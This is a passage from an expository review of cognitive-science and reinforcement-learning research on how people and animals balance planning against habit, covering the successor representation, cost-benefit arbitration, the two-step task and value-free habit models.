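If the striatum receives an input that identifies only the current state, δ changes the value of that state alone. If the input is instead the current row of M, δ adjusts a weight for every state the agent expects to visit, in proportion to the forecast:

w(i) ← w(i) + α × δ × M(s, i)

When the forecast is accurate, the right weights are the rewards of the individual states, so a new reward in one state changes the value of every state whose forecast includes that state. Russek and colleagues suggest that the first arrangement operates in the dorsolateral striatum and the second in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. This fits evidence that rats with dorsomedial damage stop responding to devaluation.

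Dopamine would not train the forecast, which needs a separate error for each column of M. Cells that fire one after another could learn the forecast by strengthening their connections. The proposal also doesn't explain why dopamine measures in people track model-based control in particular, since a shared signal should affect both kinds of learning. Russek and colleagues suggest that dopamine may matter for model-based control because it supports working memory or regulates mental effort.

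They also simulated three versions of the successor representation in grid mazes. The first learned M by the rule above. After exploring freely, it found the shortest path to a newly placed reward, but it headed straight for a barrier that it had encountered only from the adjacent square. The second version stored T and recalculated M before each choice. It found a way around the barrier but failed policy revaluation, because T still reflected its old choices.

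The third, SR-Dyna, replayed remembered moves between choices. At each replayed step, it updated the forecast assuming it would take the best next action, even if it had originally taken a different one. With 10,000 replayed moves, it passed all three tests. With too few, it still adapted to new rewards but failed the other two tests. Ordinary Dyna, which uses replay to update values directly, failed all three when it had too few replayed moves. Shortening people's rests or giving them a distracting task between trials could show whether people depend on replay.

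The hippocampus is a likely place for the forecast. Its place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, but their activity also depends on where the animal usually goes next and where the rewards are. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* extends the idea to the subiculum, a neighbouring region. Forecasts built from place-cell activity and the paths of real rodents closely resembled the responses recorded there. This suggests that the subiculum could carry a forecast, but doesn't establish that the animals use the forecast to make choices.

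### Later tests

Newer experiments support a mixture, though not always the same one. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, tracked people's learning trial by trial and found that people differed in how much they relied on the successor representation. They relied on it more when the task made long-run forecasts more useful, and less when it made them less useful. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024) reports an experiment set in a virtual museum. The successor representation best explained how quickly people responded, but a model that explicitly represented the museum's wings better explained their choices. People may therefore use a forecast to anticipate what comes next but choose by some other means.

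A forecast that stops updating could even support a habit. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (Shimomura, Kato and Morita, 2021) models a person who has gone to the pub after work for so long that they represent each step of the journey only by how close it is to the drink. If the person starts to resist, the fixed forecast no longer matches their behaviour. In the simulations, each drink they did have was then better than expected, and this continued indefinitely, which could make the routine hard to give up.

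Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, looked for both the ordinary and the rigid forecast in 520 drinkers, half of them high-risk drinkers. They preregistered their hypotheses. Participants moved through ten-state environments, collecting either cash in a virtual flat or drinks in a virtual bar. High-risk drinkers showed no more sign of either forecast than low-risk drinkers.

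The asymmetry between rewards and transitions appeared again, and among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the flat it was more extreme than in 2017. They adapted well to new rewards, but after transition changes they switched no more often than in the control condition (p = 0.86). However, they adapted to policy revaluation about as well as to reward revaluation, which the standard successor representation cannot explain. This result also makes it plausible again that people plan but learn new transitions slowly, an explanation the castle experiment had seemed to rule out.

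Musial and colleagues favour a different explanation. Every participant had to take each of the four paths once before choosing freely, so they may have built a forecast that treated all the paths as equally likely. In the four-state maze, this forecast would give each room 0.405 expected visits. Once the 50 pellets appeared, going in would be worth 0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 50 = 24.3, so the rat would rightly refuse an offer of 20.

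Across the whole sample, a model that combined such a forecast with model-free values fitted somewhat better than one that combined model-free values with slow-learning planning. People also answered about 47 milliseconds faster after transition changes than after reward changes, although planning should take extra time. Musial and colleagues devised these models after seeing the results, and they accept that slow learning about transitions remains possible. More trials to relearn the transitions would help distinguish the two explanations, because people who plan would catch up but people who rely on a stored forecast would not.

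### Successor features

A full table becomes impractical as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states, M has a million entries, and an agent that sees the world through a camera may never encounter exactly the same state twice. Engineers therefore predict features of states instead of the states themselves. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* (2025) describes successor features as a weighted expectation of the future values of a chosen function of the state. If that function marks which state the agent is in, the result is the successor representation.

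Barreto, Dabney and Munos (2016), in *Successor Features For Transfer In Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea for agents whose rewards change while the world works as before. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features and w says how much each is worth. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in state s and then following a particular policy. The value of the action is then:

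Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Imagine a household robot that has learned two routes from the hall. It expects to collect two cups and use three units of battery on the kitchen route, and to collect two books and use one unit on the study route. If a cup is worth 5, a book 1 and a unit of battery used −1, the kitchen route is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the study route 2 − 1 = 1. If the owner's needs change so that a book is worth 5 and a cup 1, the kitchen route falls to −1 and the study route rises to 9, so the robot switches to the study route without any practice at the new task.

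Barreto and colleagues combine this with generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent works out the value of every action under each of its stored policies, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If its forecasts are accurate, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any single stored policy, and it can do better because it can draw on different policies at different points.

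The robot still needs to be given the new weights or learn them from a few rewards, and the features have to cover whatever the owner now cares about. If the owner wants the plants watered and no feature records watering, the forecasts are of little use. If someone locks the study, the robot keeps valuing that route at 9 until it relearns the forecast.

### Why new rewards do not reveal planning

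A rat with a successor representation passes the devaluation test. Its forecast links pressing the lever to the pellet, so when a large meal reduces the pellet's value to 0, the value of pressing also falls to 0. In the two-step task, the forecast includes the fact that B leads to blue more often than A does, so after a rare win in blue the player leans towards B, much as someone planning would. That part of the forecast stays accurate because the transitions are fixed.

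An immediate response to a new reward therefore shows that an agent, whether a rat or a trained network, isn't relying on stored values alone, but it doesn't show that the agent planned. An agent that responds this way without planning is still goal-directed to a degree. It meets Dickinson's desire criterion, but its beliefs about where its actions lead can be out of date after a change further along the route.

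A better test of planning changes a transition partway along a route, lets the agent discover the change only by starting from that point, and then records its first choice from the original start. Success is evidence against a simple stored forecast, but the experimenter also has to limit the time for replay, since SR-Dyna can pass with enough replay. Failure is harder to interpret because the agent may not have registered the change, which the experimenter has to check separately, as in the devaluation test.

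## When is planning worth its cost to people?

People who can plan often act on stored values or forecasts instead. These shortcuts take little effort, and while circumstances stay the same they usually lead to the choice that planning would have reached. Psychologists use the term arbitration for the process that decides how much planning or habit controls a choice. In the earliest formal theory, the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. In later theories, it weighs the benefit of planning against the effort it would take.

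### Trusting the more certain estimate

In the 2005 theory of Daw and colleagues, model-based values lose accuracy with every step of search, because the brain has to skip some paths and makes small errors on the others. Stored values avoid these errors but take many trials to learn. The brain compares the uncertainty of the two estimates separately for each action. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds. Someone who knows that a coin is fair knows exactly what a bet on it is worth, even though the bet is risky.

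In simulations of the lever task, the model-based estimates were more certain early on, because each new experience immediately improved the estimates for the whole sequence. After long training, the stored value of the lever press became more certain than the model-based estimate. Evaluating the press takes one more step of search than evaluating the visit to the food tray, which adds error, so the press became habitual while the tray visit stayed model-based. Rats show the same pattern, although the evidence about tray visits is more limited.

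The simulated agent also allows for changes in the world, so it gives old experience less weight and never becomes fully certain of anything. This helps explain why rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Their experience is spread over more situations, so each stored value is based on fewer recent experiences.

The theory leads to an unusual prediction about rats that have to taste a food in a new state of hunger before they adjust their lever pressing. Psychologists usually think the rat learns from the taste what the food is now worth. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste makes the model-based estimate more certain, which lets that estimate control the rat's behavior. If they are right, rats with damage that disables the habit system should adjust without tasting the food first.

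In their 2018 review, Kool and colleagues describe a related 2014 model that scores each system by the size of its recent prediction errors. It includes a fixed bias towards model-free control to account for the effort of planning. In the 2005 theory, the difficulty of planning matters only because it makes the estimates less accurate. Under either model, people have no reason to think harder when more money is at stake.

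### Putting a price on time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, gave planning an explicit price. They assumed that planning finds the true value of an action but takes time, and that the agent could have spent this time earning rewards by habit. Their theory and most later ones share a rule:

plan if (expected value of the choice after planning − expected value of the choice without it) > cost of computing

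In the 2011 version, the cost is R̄ × τ, where R̄ is the agent's average reward per second and τ (tau) is the number of seconds that planning takes. The left-hand side is the value of perfect information, which is the agent's gain from learning an action's true value, averaged over all the values it considers possible. Suppose that the agent's stored values rank a₁ first and a₂ second, with values Q(a₁) and Q(a₂). If the agent learns that some other action is really worth q, it gains q − Q(a₁) when q is larger than Q(a₁). If it learns that a₁ is really worth q, it gains Q(a₂) − q when q is smaller than Q(a₂). In all other cases it gains nothing, because the information would not change its choice.

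In a hypothetical game, a player repeatedly chooses between A and B. The player knows that A pays 6 pence and that B pays 5 pence on average, so without planning the player takes A. Planning would reveal what B pays this time, but it takes two seconds. The player earns about half a penny per second, so planning costs about 1 penny in lost earnings.

| Situation | A pays | B pays one of these, with equal chance | Expected gain from planning | Cost of planning | Better option |
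|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task | 6 | 1 or 9 | 1.5 | 1 | Plan |
| Well-practised task | 6 | 3 or 7 | 0.5 | 1 | Habit |
| Well-practised, one round at five times the stakes | 30 | 15 or 35 | 2.5 | 1 | Plan |
| Well-practised, every round at five times the stakes | 30 | 15 or 35 | 2.5 | 5 | Habit |

In the new task, there is a 50% chance that planning reveals that B is worth 9 pence, 3 more than A. Otherwise the player stays with A and gains nothing, so the average gain is 1.5 pence. Practice narrows the range of B's possible values. If B is worth either 3 or 7, the average gain is half a penny, which is less than planning costs. If the range narrowed further to 4 or 6, B would never be worth more than A, so planning would not be worth any cost.

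If a single round pays five times as much, the gain from planning in that round is also five times as large, while the player's average earnings barely change, so planning becomes worthwhile again. If every round pays five times as much, the player's time also becomes five times as valuable, and planning loses that advantage. This second result assumes that the cost of planning is the money the player could have earned in that time. If people avoid planning because it feels effortful, a lasting rise in pay could still make them plan more.

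### Why practice hands control to habit

Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation test after short and long training. An agent with 40 training trials was still planning when the food became worthless, and its chance of pressing the lever dropped at once to 50%, the same as for the alternative action. An agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and it kept pressing after the food lost its value. But because the test delivers no food, the agent's average reward gradually fell to zero, and so did the value of its time. Planning then became worthwhile again, and the agent pressed less.

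In this model, practice makes each stored value more precise. It also separates the values of good and bad actions, so further information is less likely to change which action looks best. This second effect gives a different explanation of why rats with two levers remain goal-directed. When the two foods are about equally attractive, the agent can never be sure which lever is better, so further information remains useful. Keramati and colleagues predict that habit would take over if one food were clearly better. In the 2005 theory, the relative value of the foods makes no difference.

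Some of the evidence on timing fits the model. Rats in a T-shaped maze pause at the junction and look back and forth between the arms, but they do this much less after long training. In one experiment, people learning when to respond and when to hold back took longer to start a response while they were working out the rule, and again after the rule reversed. Their movements took the same time throughout, so general hesitation is an unlikely explanation. People also take longer to respond when they have more options, but this effect disappears with practice. The model reproduces the change with practice, but it predicts that response time rises linearly with the number of options, while the actual increase is logarithmic.

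Response times in the two-step task are harder to explain. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) tested a model in which people deliberate longer when the options are close in value. The model explained how long 23 players took to make their second choice but not their first, which is the one that requires planning. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues attribute this failure to the design of the task. Another possible reason is that some players had worked out their first choice before the trial began.

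The rule also fits the two-step task, where practice made people better able to plan under cognitive load. The task's drifting rewards maintain the gain from planning, while familiarity with the transitions probably reduces the effort it takes. The effect of practice depends on how much it reduces that gain compared with the effort. Even in stable tasks, experimenters have often failed to produce habits in people through practice alone.

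Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their 2011 model. The decision to plan depends on how uncertain the stored values are, and being told something does not change those values. Under the model, a driver who hears that the usual road is closed would stay just as certain of the stored value of taking it and so might never start planning, whereas real drivers change their route. The model also assumes that planning always gives the right answer, which is reasonable for a well-understood lever but not for a game whose rewards the player can only estimate.

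### Planning part of the way

So far the choice has been whether to plan at all, but people can also plan a few steps and then fall back on habit. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". An agent that looks k steps ahead values an action as:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (stored value of the best action from there)

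An agent that looks k steps ahead relies entirely on habit when k is 0 and entirely on planning when k reaches the end of the task. Suppose an agent looks two steps ahead, expects rewards of 0 and then 2, and has a stored value of 10 for what follows. With γ at 0.9, it values the action at 0 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 9.9. If the reward of 2 disappeared, the agent would respond immediately. But if the 10 came from a food it no longer wanted, it would still value the action at 9.9. An agent that plans can therefore fail a devaluation test if the outcome lies too far ahead.

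To look for partial planning in people, the experimenters added a stage to the two-step task. The player made two choices, each with a common (70%) and a rare (30%) result, and reached one of four end states. Only one end state held a reward at any time. The reward stayed there for about five trials and then moved at random. After a win, the three strategies lead to different first choices on the next trial:

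| First and second transitions | Habit (k = 0) | Partial planning (k = 1) | Full planning (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Repeat | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare, common | Repeat | Switch | Switch |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Fifteen people had two seconds to make each choice, and another 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the model that best explained the first choice combined full and partial planning and included no pure habit. The hurried group gave more weight to partial planning (p < 0.01). At the second choice, only one step remained, so the alternatives were planning and habit. The average weight on habit was 0.37 for the group with more time and 0.59 for the hurried group.

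These results suggest that people under time pressure plan less far ahead rather than stop planning. The groups were small, though, and one prediction was only partly confirmed, because the hurried group showed a stronger pattern of partial planning after wins (p = 0.034) but not after losses (p = 0.9).

Kuperwajs and colleagues review other ways people save effort. People stop considering a path that looks unpromising early on, even when the best route starts with a large loss. In a game where people traced a route through discs scrolling down a screen, they saved effort by looking fewer steps ahead or updating their plan less often, rather than by calculating less precisely.

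### Deciding what to think about

A person who plans has to decide which possibilities to consider and how far ahead to look. Resource-rational theories treat this as a problem of making the best use of limited time and computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that these theories specify which mental operations people have available and how much time and computation each one takes, so that each operation can be treated as a kind of action. The person can examine one more possible future or stop and act on the best plan so far. Examining another is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the resources it uses. Engineers can similarly penalize a network for using computation during training.

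Psychologists can't observe planning directly, so they built a task called Mouselab-MDP that records it as mouse clicks. The player sees a web of circles and chooses a route of three moves. Each of the 16 circles ahead hides −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Clicking a circle reveals its points but requires a three-second wait, and at first the player can click only circles next to the start or one already open. The experimenters could calculate the best possible clicking strategy for any penalty per click and compare it with what people did.

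On average, people earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. About 82% of their clicks continued a route that looked best so far, compared with 52% for random clicking. They tended to stop once one route was clearly ahead of the next best. The resource-rational model explained 45 people's clicks best, while a simpler strategy of always following the most promising route explained 41 people's clicks better. The simpler strategy was close to the best possible in this web, so the experiment could not show whether people were adapting to the task or always search this way.

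A second experiment varied where the large gains and losses could appear. When they could appear only on the first step of each route, people tended to check the first steps of several routes. When they were on the last step, people tended to follow one route to its end. When they could be anywhere, people's next click depended on what the previous click had revealed. These strategies are roughly the optimal ones under the resource-rational model.

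In a third experiment, players could open any circle at any time. Many began at the end of the routes when the largest values were there. When working forwards had no advantage, 92% of players' clicks still followed on from an open circle, compared with 76% for the model. Working forwards this often did little harm to their performance.

These are some of the most direct data on how people plan. The way people changed strategy between webs is better evidence for the theory than their high scores in any one web. But a click with a fixed delay is an imperfect substitute for a thought. The experimenters set the delay and showed all the possibilities on the screen, whereas someone planning in their head has to remember what they have already considered.

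In a dissertation on how people differ in planning, Felso used the same task to estimate each person's planning costs, such as the cost of looking further ahead. Planning that looks poor may be the best choice for someone who finds planning hard. But a researcher with enough freedom to choose the costs could make almost any amount of planning look rational, which would make the explanation circular. A fair test would estimate a person's costs in one setting and use them to predict how that person plans in another.

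### A version of the two-step task where planning pays

If people weigh the costs and benefits of planning, they should plan more in tasks where it increases their earnings more. The original two-step task is a poor test of this prediction. In 2016, Kool and colleagues simulated players whose weight on planning ranged from 0 to 1, across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in their choices. Using 1,000 sets of drifting rewards, they found almost no relation between planning and earnings at any setting.

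They identified five reasons:

- The chances of reward stay between 25% and 75%, so the options are often similar.
- These chances drift slowly enough for stored values to keep up.
- Rare transitions take planners to the wrong state 30% of the time.
- Each second-stage state offers two options, so both states usually contain a reasonably good one.
- A single win or loss reveals little about an option's chance of paying.

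Changing any one of these features made little difference. Changing all five strengthened the relation between planning and reward about 230 times.

The new version has no rare transitions. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. Each planet has one alien, which gives between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts change quickly. After a good result on the red planet, a model-based player will choose the red-planet ship from either pair. A model-free player learns about each pair separately, so a reward won with one pair does not affect choices between the other two ships.

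Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online to play 125 trials of one of the two versions, and analysed data from 381 of them. People who planned more earned reliably more in the new version (r = 0.55, p < 0.001) but not in the original (r = 0.10, p = 0.15). After adjustment for how generous each person's rewards were, full planning earned 0.51 points per trial more than no planning in the new version and 0.01 more in the original. At the rates the experimenters paid, that comes to about 32 cents per session in the new version and just over 1 cent in the original.

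The median weight on planning was 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the new version (p < 0.001). This fits the cost-benefit rule, but the games differ in other ways. Fixed transitions may make planning easier, and the possibility of losing points may make people more careful. Results from the new version also cannot distinguish planning from a successor representation, because a person with a stored forecast that both red-planet ships lead to the red planet would use a new reward found through one pair of ships when choosing from the other pair.

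### Raising the stakes

In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) varied the value of planning within a single game. At the start of each trial, a cue told players whether rewards would be worth their usual amount or five times as much. The computer chose the stakes at random, so players could not prepare for them. Each player faced both levels under otherwise identical rules.

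In the new version of the task, people relied more on model-based control when the stakes were high. When the experimenters added the same stakes to the original version, where planning earns almost nothing, people did not plan more. This suggests that they weren't simply thinking harder whenever more money was involved. The rule predicts both results because high stakes multiply the gain from planning by five, which may be enough to justify the effort in the new version but not in the original, where the gain is still tiny.

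Theories based only on certainty cannot explain the effect in the new version, because multiplying a reward by five does not make either system's predictions more accurate. Kool and colleagues' 2018 review argues that the 2011 theory has trouble too, because it bases the decision to plan on uncertainty in the stored values. But that theory could explain more planning on high-stakes trials if the cue multiplied all the possible values by five, as in the worked example. It would then predict more planning in the original version as well, because it assumes that planning always provides perfect information, so the lack of an effect there is harder for it to explain.

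That result is not conclusive, however, because the two versions differ in all five features, and planning may be harder to increase, or harder to measure, in the original. A cleaner test would keep the rules the same and change only how much people earn by planning.

### Why plan when it hardly pays?

People plan in the original task even though planning takes effort and earns them almost nothing, which means that nobody should plan there on a strict reading of the cost-benefit rule. Kool and colleagues suggested in 2016 that players may expect planning to help because it is usually more useful in everyday life. The experimenters also train players carefully on the transitions, so players may assume they are supposed to use this knowledge.

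A third suggestion is that people learn the value of a strategy much as they learn the value of an action. On this account, they keep a running record of how much reward planning and habit have each brought in a particular task, subtract an amount for the effort of planning, and favour the one with the higher total. There is good evidence that people count mental effort as a drawback. When they can choose freely between tasks, they tend to pick the one that needs less mental control, though they may choose the harder one for a reward.

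These suggestions are difficult to apply to the original task all at once. If players expect planning to help because it does in everyday life, they should plan more when the stakes are high. If they have learned that planning does not help in this game, they should gradually stop. In the experiments, players continued to plan but did not respond to the stakes. Perhaps they plan a modest amount by default and plan more only when experience shows that it helps. Researchers could test this by tracking how planning changes over a long session and whether stakes affect it only after players have had time to learn how much it helps.

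Deciding whether to plan also takes computation. A person who first worked out the full benefit of planning would already have done much of the work they were trying to avoid, and might then need to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile. The 2011 model limits this problem by using a quick formula and information the habit system already holds. Learned strategy values avoid it more completely because the person only has to look them up, but they can go out of date like any other stored value. Someone who has learned that planning is useless in a familiar task may fail to notice when it becomes useful.

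In some cases, people may not weigh the effort of planning against its benefits at all. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a model that adds 1 to a count each time a person takes an action in a given context. As the count grows, repetition has more influence on the next choice, so the person appears to have decided that planning is no longer worth the effort. This could explain a gradual shift towards habit in a stable task. It does not explain why people plan more on a randomly chosen trial with higher stakes, because the count is the same whether the trial is worth one point or five.

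## How well does the model-based/model-free division hold up?

Researchers usually infer planning or habit from a pattern in people's choices, but quite different processes, including simple repetition, can produce the same pattern.

### Planning patterns without planning

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated agents playing a simplified two-step task. Option A leads to pink 80% of the time, and option B leads to blue 80% of the time. Each colour then offers a single action, which is rewarded 80% of the time in one colour and 20% in the other. These reward probabilities swap every 50 trials, so the game is always in a hidden "pink phase" or "blue phase", named after the colour that is rewarded more often.

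One agent estimates how likely each phase is and follows a fixed rule, which is to choose A in the pink phase and B in the blue phase. Suppose it thinks that the phases are equally likely, picks A, lands in blue through a rare transition and wins. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the game is in the blue phase is now:

P(blue phase | win in blue) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The agent also allows a 2% chance that the phase has just changed, which lowers the figure to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.788. The same calculation covers all four results of choosing A:

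| Result of choosing A | Chance of blue phase | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition to pink, win | 0.212 | A |
| Rare transition to blue, win | 0.788 | B |
| Common transition to pink, loss | 0.788 | B |
| Rare transition to blue, loss | 0.212 | A |

The agent stays after common wins and rare losses and switches otherwise, which is the standard sign of model-based control. But its rule doesn't include where A or B leads. The agent could have learned by trial and error that A tends to be rewarded in one phase and B in the other, although Akam and colleagues gave it the finished rule rather than simulating that learning.

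The agent also takes account of earlier trials. If it starts out 90% sure that it is in the pink phase, one win in blue lowers this to 68% and it still chooses A. A second win in blue lowers it to 36%, and the agent switches. The influence of each trial therefore fades gradually, as it does for a planner. A simpler agent that remembers only the colour and result of the last trial is easier to tell apart from a planner, because earlier trials have no effect on it.

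An agent has good reason to learn the hidden phases. In the simplified game, an agent that tracked them did about as well as the best model-based agent, which won on 64.9% of trials, while a standard model-free agent won on 59.4%. Akam and colleagues could tell the phase-tracking and model-based agents apart by fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials per agent, but a typical human player completes only about 200.

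Another problem with the simplified task is that even a standard model-free agent shows the interaction between reward and transition. When such an agent clearly prefers one option, that option is usually the better one, so it produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. The agent then tends to repeat its choice after these results because it already preferred the option, regardless of what it learned from the trial. Adding a predictor for whether the player chose the better option removes this false sign of planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that fairly small changes to the design can make purely model-free agents look model-based.

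Akam and colleagues think most of the human evidence still holds despite this. The false interaction is very weak in the original task, where players know the transitions in advance and have little time to discover the hidden pattern. Tracking phases is more plausible for animals with long training. It may also explain why the practised players studied by Economides and colleagues no longer showed less planning under load, since they might have replaced planning with a learned rule.

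Akam and colleagues suggest reversing the transitions from time to time, so that no simple rule linking the last reward to the next choice keeps working. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave a game of this kind to 42 people without first explaining its structure. It was too complex for most of them, and explaining the structure did not lead to more planning. A test that rules out such rules may therefore be too hard for its participants.

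### Habit or misunderstanding?

Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake planning for habit. *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2019) argues that many players plan with a wrong idea of how the game works.

A player might think the blue state reached from A is a different place from the blue state reached from B. If this player starts with the values and learning rate from the earlier two-step example, picks A, lands in blue and wins, the value of "blue after A" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The value of A becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. The value of B stays at 0.5, because the player doesn't think B leads to the place where they won. The player therefore chooses A again, as a model-free learner would.

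Using the same β of 5, the player's chances of repeating A are:

| Previous trial | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 62% | 71% |
| Rare transition, reward | 38% | 59% |
| Common transition, no reward | 38% | 29% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 62% | 41% |

When a player plans with the wrong model, reward makes them more likely to repeat a choice after both common and rare transitions, but the effect is larger after common ones. Researchers would normally interpret this pattern as a mixture of habit and planning, even though the player only plans.

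Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea by accident. Their paper *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes an earlier experiment in which reward sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither model-based nor model-free control could explain. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a physical cause for each event. In one version, players fly to a mountain on a magic carpet, which the wind occasionally blows to a different mountain. With these instructions, people's choices showed little or no model-free influence.

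The experiment involved only 45 people across two stories. When other researchers repeated the magic-carpet version with 59 people, they found the usual mixture of planning and model-free choice. Excluding players who had failed questions about the rules made no meaningful difference. Clear instructions may still help, but they do not reliably remove the model-free pattern.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues instead told people almost nothing about the task. In their version with fixed transitions, 67 healthy volunteers had to discover the structure themselves. In the first 300 trials, reward strongly affected whether they repeated a choice, with no reliable interaction between reward and transition. By the third session of 300 trials, only 10 of the 67 were detectably using model-based control. Once the experimenters explained the structure, planning increased sharply.

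Instructions greatly affect how much people plan. But Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three models of people planning with wrong beliefs, and all three fitted the choices made before the explanation worse than the traditional models did. At that stage, people seem to have been reinforcing rewarded choices rather than planning with one of these mistakes.

In the same experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were less likely to develop model-based control from experience alone, but the explanation increased their planning about as much as it did in healthy volunteers. At least in this game, they seem to have more trouble discovering the structure than using it. This fits Seow and colleagues' finding that compulsive people had a poor internal picture of the task.

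Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give another reason to doubt that wrong models explain all behaviour that looks model-free. People look more model-free when they have a second task and less so when the stakes are high. This makes sense if model-free choice saves effort, but there is no obvious reason why planning with a wrong model would be easier than planning with a right one. They also point out that some wrong model can always reproduce model-free behaviour, such as a belief that repeating rewarded choices leads to more money at the end. Researchers can therefore test the explanation only if they specify the mistaken belief in advance.

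### Actions joined into sequences

Someone tying a shoelace chooses to tie the lace, and the movements follow without being chosen separately. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) proposed that habits are sequences of this kind, and that people select them by planning. They argued that such sequences could account for the model-free pattern without any stored values.

In the two-step task, a player might choose "A, then left" as a single unit. A rare transition takes them to blue, but they press left without noticing the colour, and a picture of money appears. All wins look the same, so the player learns only that "A, then left" led to money. On the next trial they repeat A because they predict that the sequence will lead to money again, so the choice looks model-free even though the prediction comes from a model.

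Morris and Cushman realised that this explanation depends on every win ending in the same screen. In their first experiment, 96 people played a version with rewards from −5 to 5 points and a different final screen for each second-stage option. A planner who chooses "A, then left" and wins in blue now learns that the left option in blue is worth a lot. The planner should then switch to B, because "B, then left" leads to that option more often.

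People still tended to repeat their first choice after a better reward, whichever transition had occurred (p < 0.0001). But they also used sequences: when they repeated a first choice that had just earned a good reward, they tended to repeat the second choice too, even if they had landed on a different colour this time. They also made that second choice faster, as you would expect if they had already decided on it.

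The second experiment tested how people choose between sequences. Both first-stage options had the same 20% chance of leading to a red state. The reward there should not affect a planner's first choice, because neither option is more likely to lead to it. But the 197 people in the analysis were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good reward in the red state. By contrast, the sequence effect appeared only after common transitions, which suggests that people planned when choosing whole sequences but relied partly on stored values when choosing single actions.

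Some of this behaviour could come from people falsely believing that an option that has just led to red is more likely to do so again. The experimenters told people otherwise and excluded those who said they doubted the rules, but some could have held the belief without reporting it. Fitting models to individual choices was also inconclusive in the first experiment, giving a 60% probability to a model with sequences and 40% to one without.

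So sequences are part of the explanation for habitual behaviour, but probably not all of it. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a later statement of the sequence theory, describes habits and goal-directed control as collaborating, with one process evaluating an action or sequence and another executing it. On this account, a driver can have a goal for the whole journey while making the individual turns out of habit.

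### Habits that store no values

Habits are supposed to be insensitive to how good an action's results are, so it is odd to explain them with stored values, which record exactly that. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, proposed that a habit is simply a link between a situation and an action that grows stronger each time the person performs the action there. In a simple version, the strength of the chosen action, H(a), and of every other action, H(b), changes as follows:

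H(a) ← H(a) + α × [1 − H(a)]

H(b) ← H(b) + α × [0 − H(b)]

Neither equation includes reward. If α is 0.1 and the strength starts at 0, ten lever presses in a row raise it to 0.65, and 50 raise it to 0.99, whether or not any food arrives. If the food stopped, a stored value would fall with each unrewarded press, but the habit's strength would keep rising as long as the rat kept pressing.

Such a habit needs another system to pick the action first. In this theory, a goal-directed system does this, and the habit system copies the actions that the goal-directed system picks most often. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* that this groups model-based and model-free learning together as goal-directed and makes habit a separate process.

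*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) found support for a similar idea in seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, people learned which of three keys went with each picture by pressing one and seeing whether it was correct. They learned two to six pictures at a time. With two pictures they could hold the answers in working memory, but with six they had to rely more on slower learning.

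Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns values should come to avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often, because it has failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they showed no reliable sign of it in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. Late in learning, people in two datasets even tended to make the error they had made more often.

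Models that combined working memory with stored values could not reproduce these errors, even when Collins let them ignore negative feedback. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a key after every press, right or wrong. This combination also fitted best in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

In a simulated game with two options, the slow process by itself performed at chance, however good the better option was. But when working memory guided some of the choices towards that option, the slow process acquired the same preference and ended up with a policy much like the one stored values would produce. The two processes together can therefore resemble value learning, even though neither learns values in the usual way.

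Collins limits the conclusion to this family of tasks. A model with all three processes fitted the data less well but could also reproduce the pattern of errors, so stored values may play a part that is hard to detect in these tasks. In some earlier experiments, people took another test later, when working memory could no longer help, and their choices looked more like the product of stored values.

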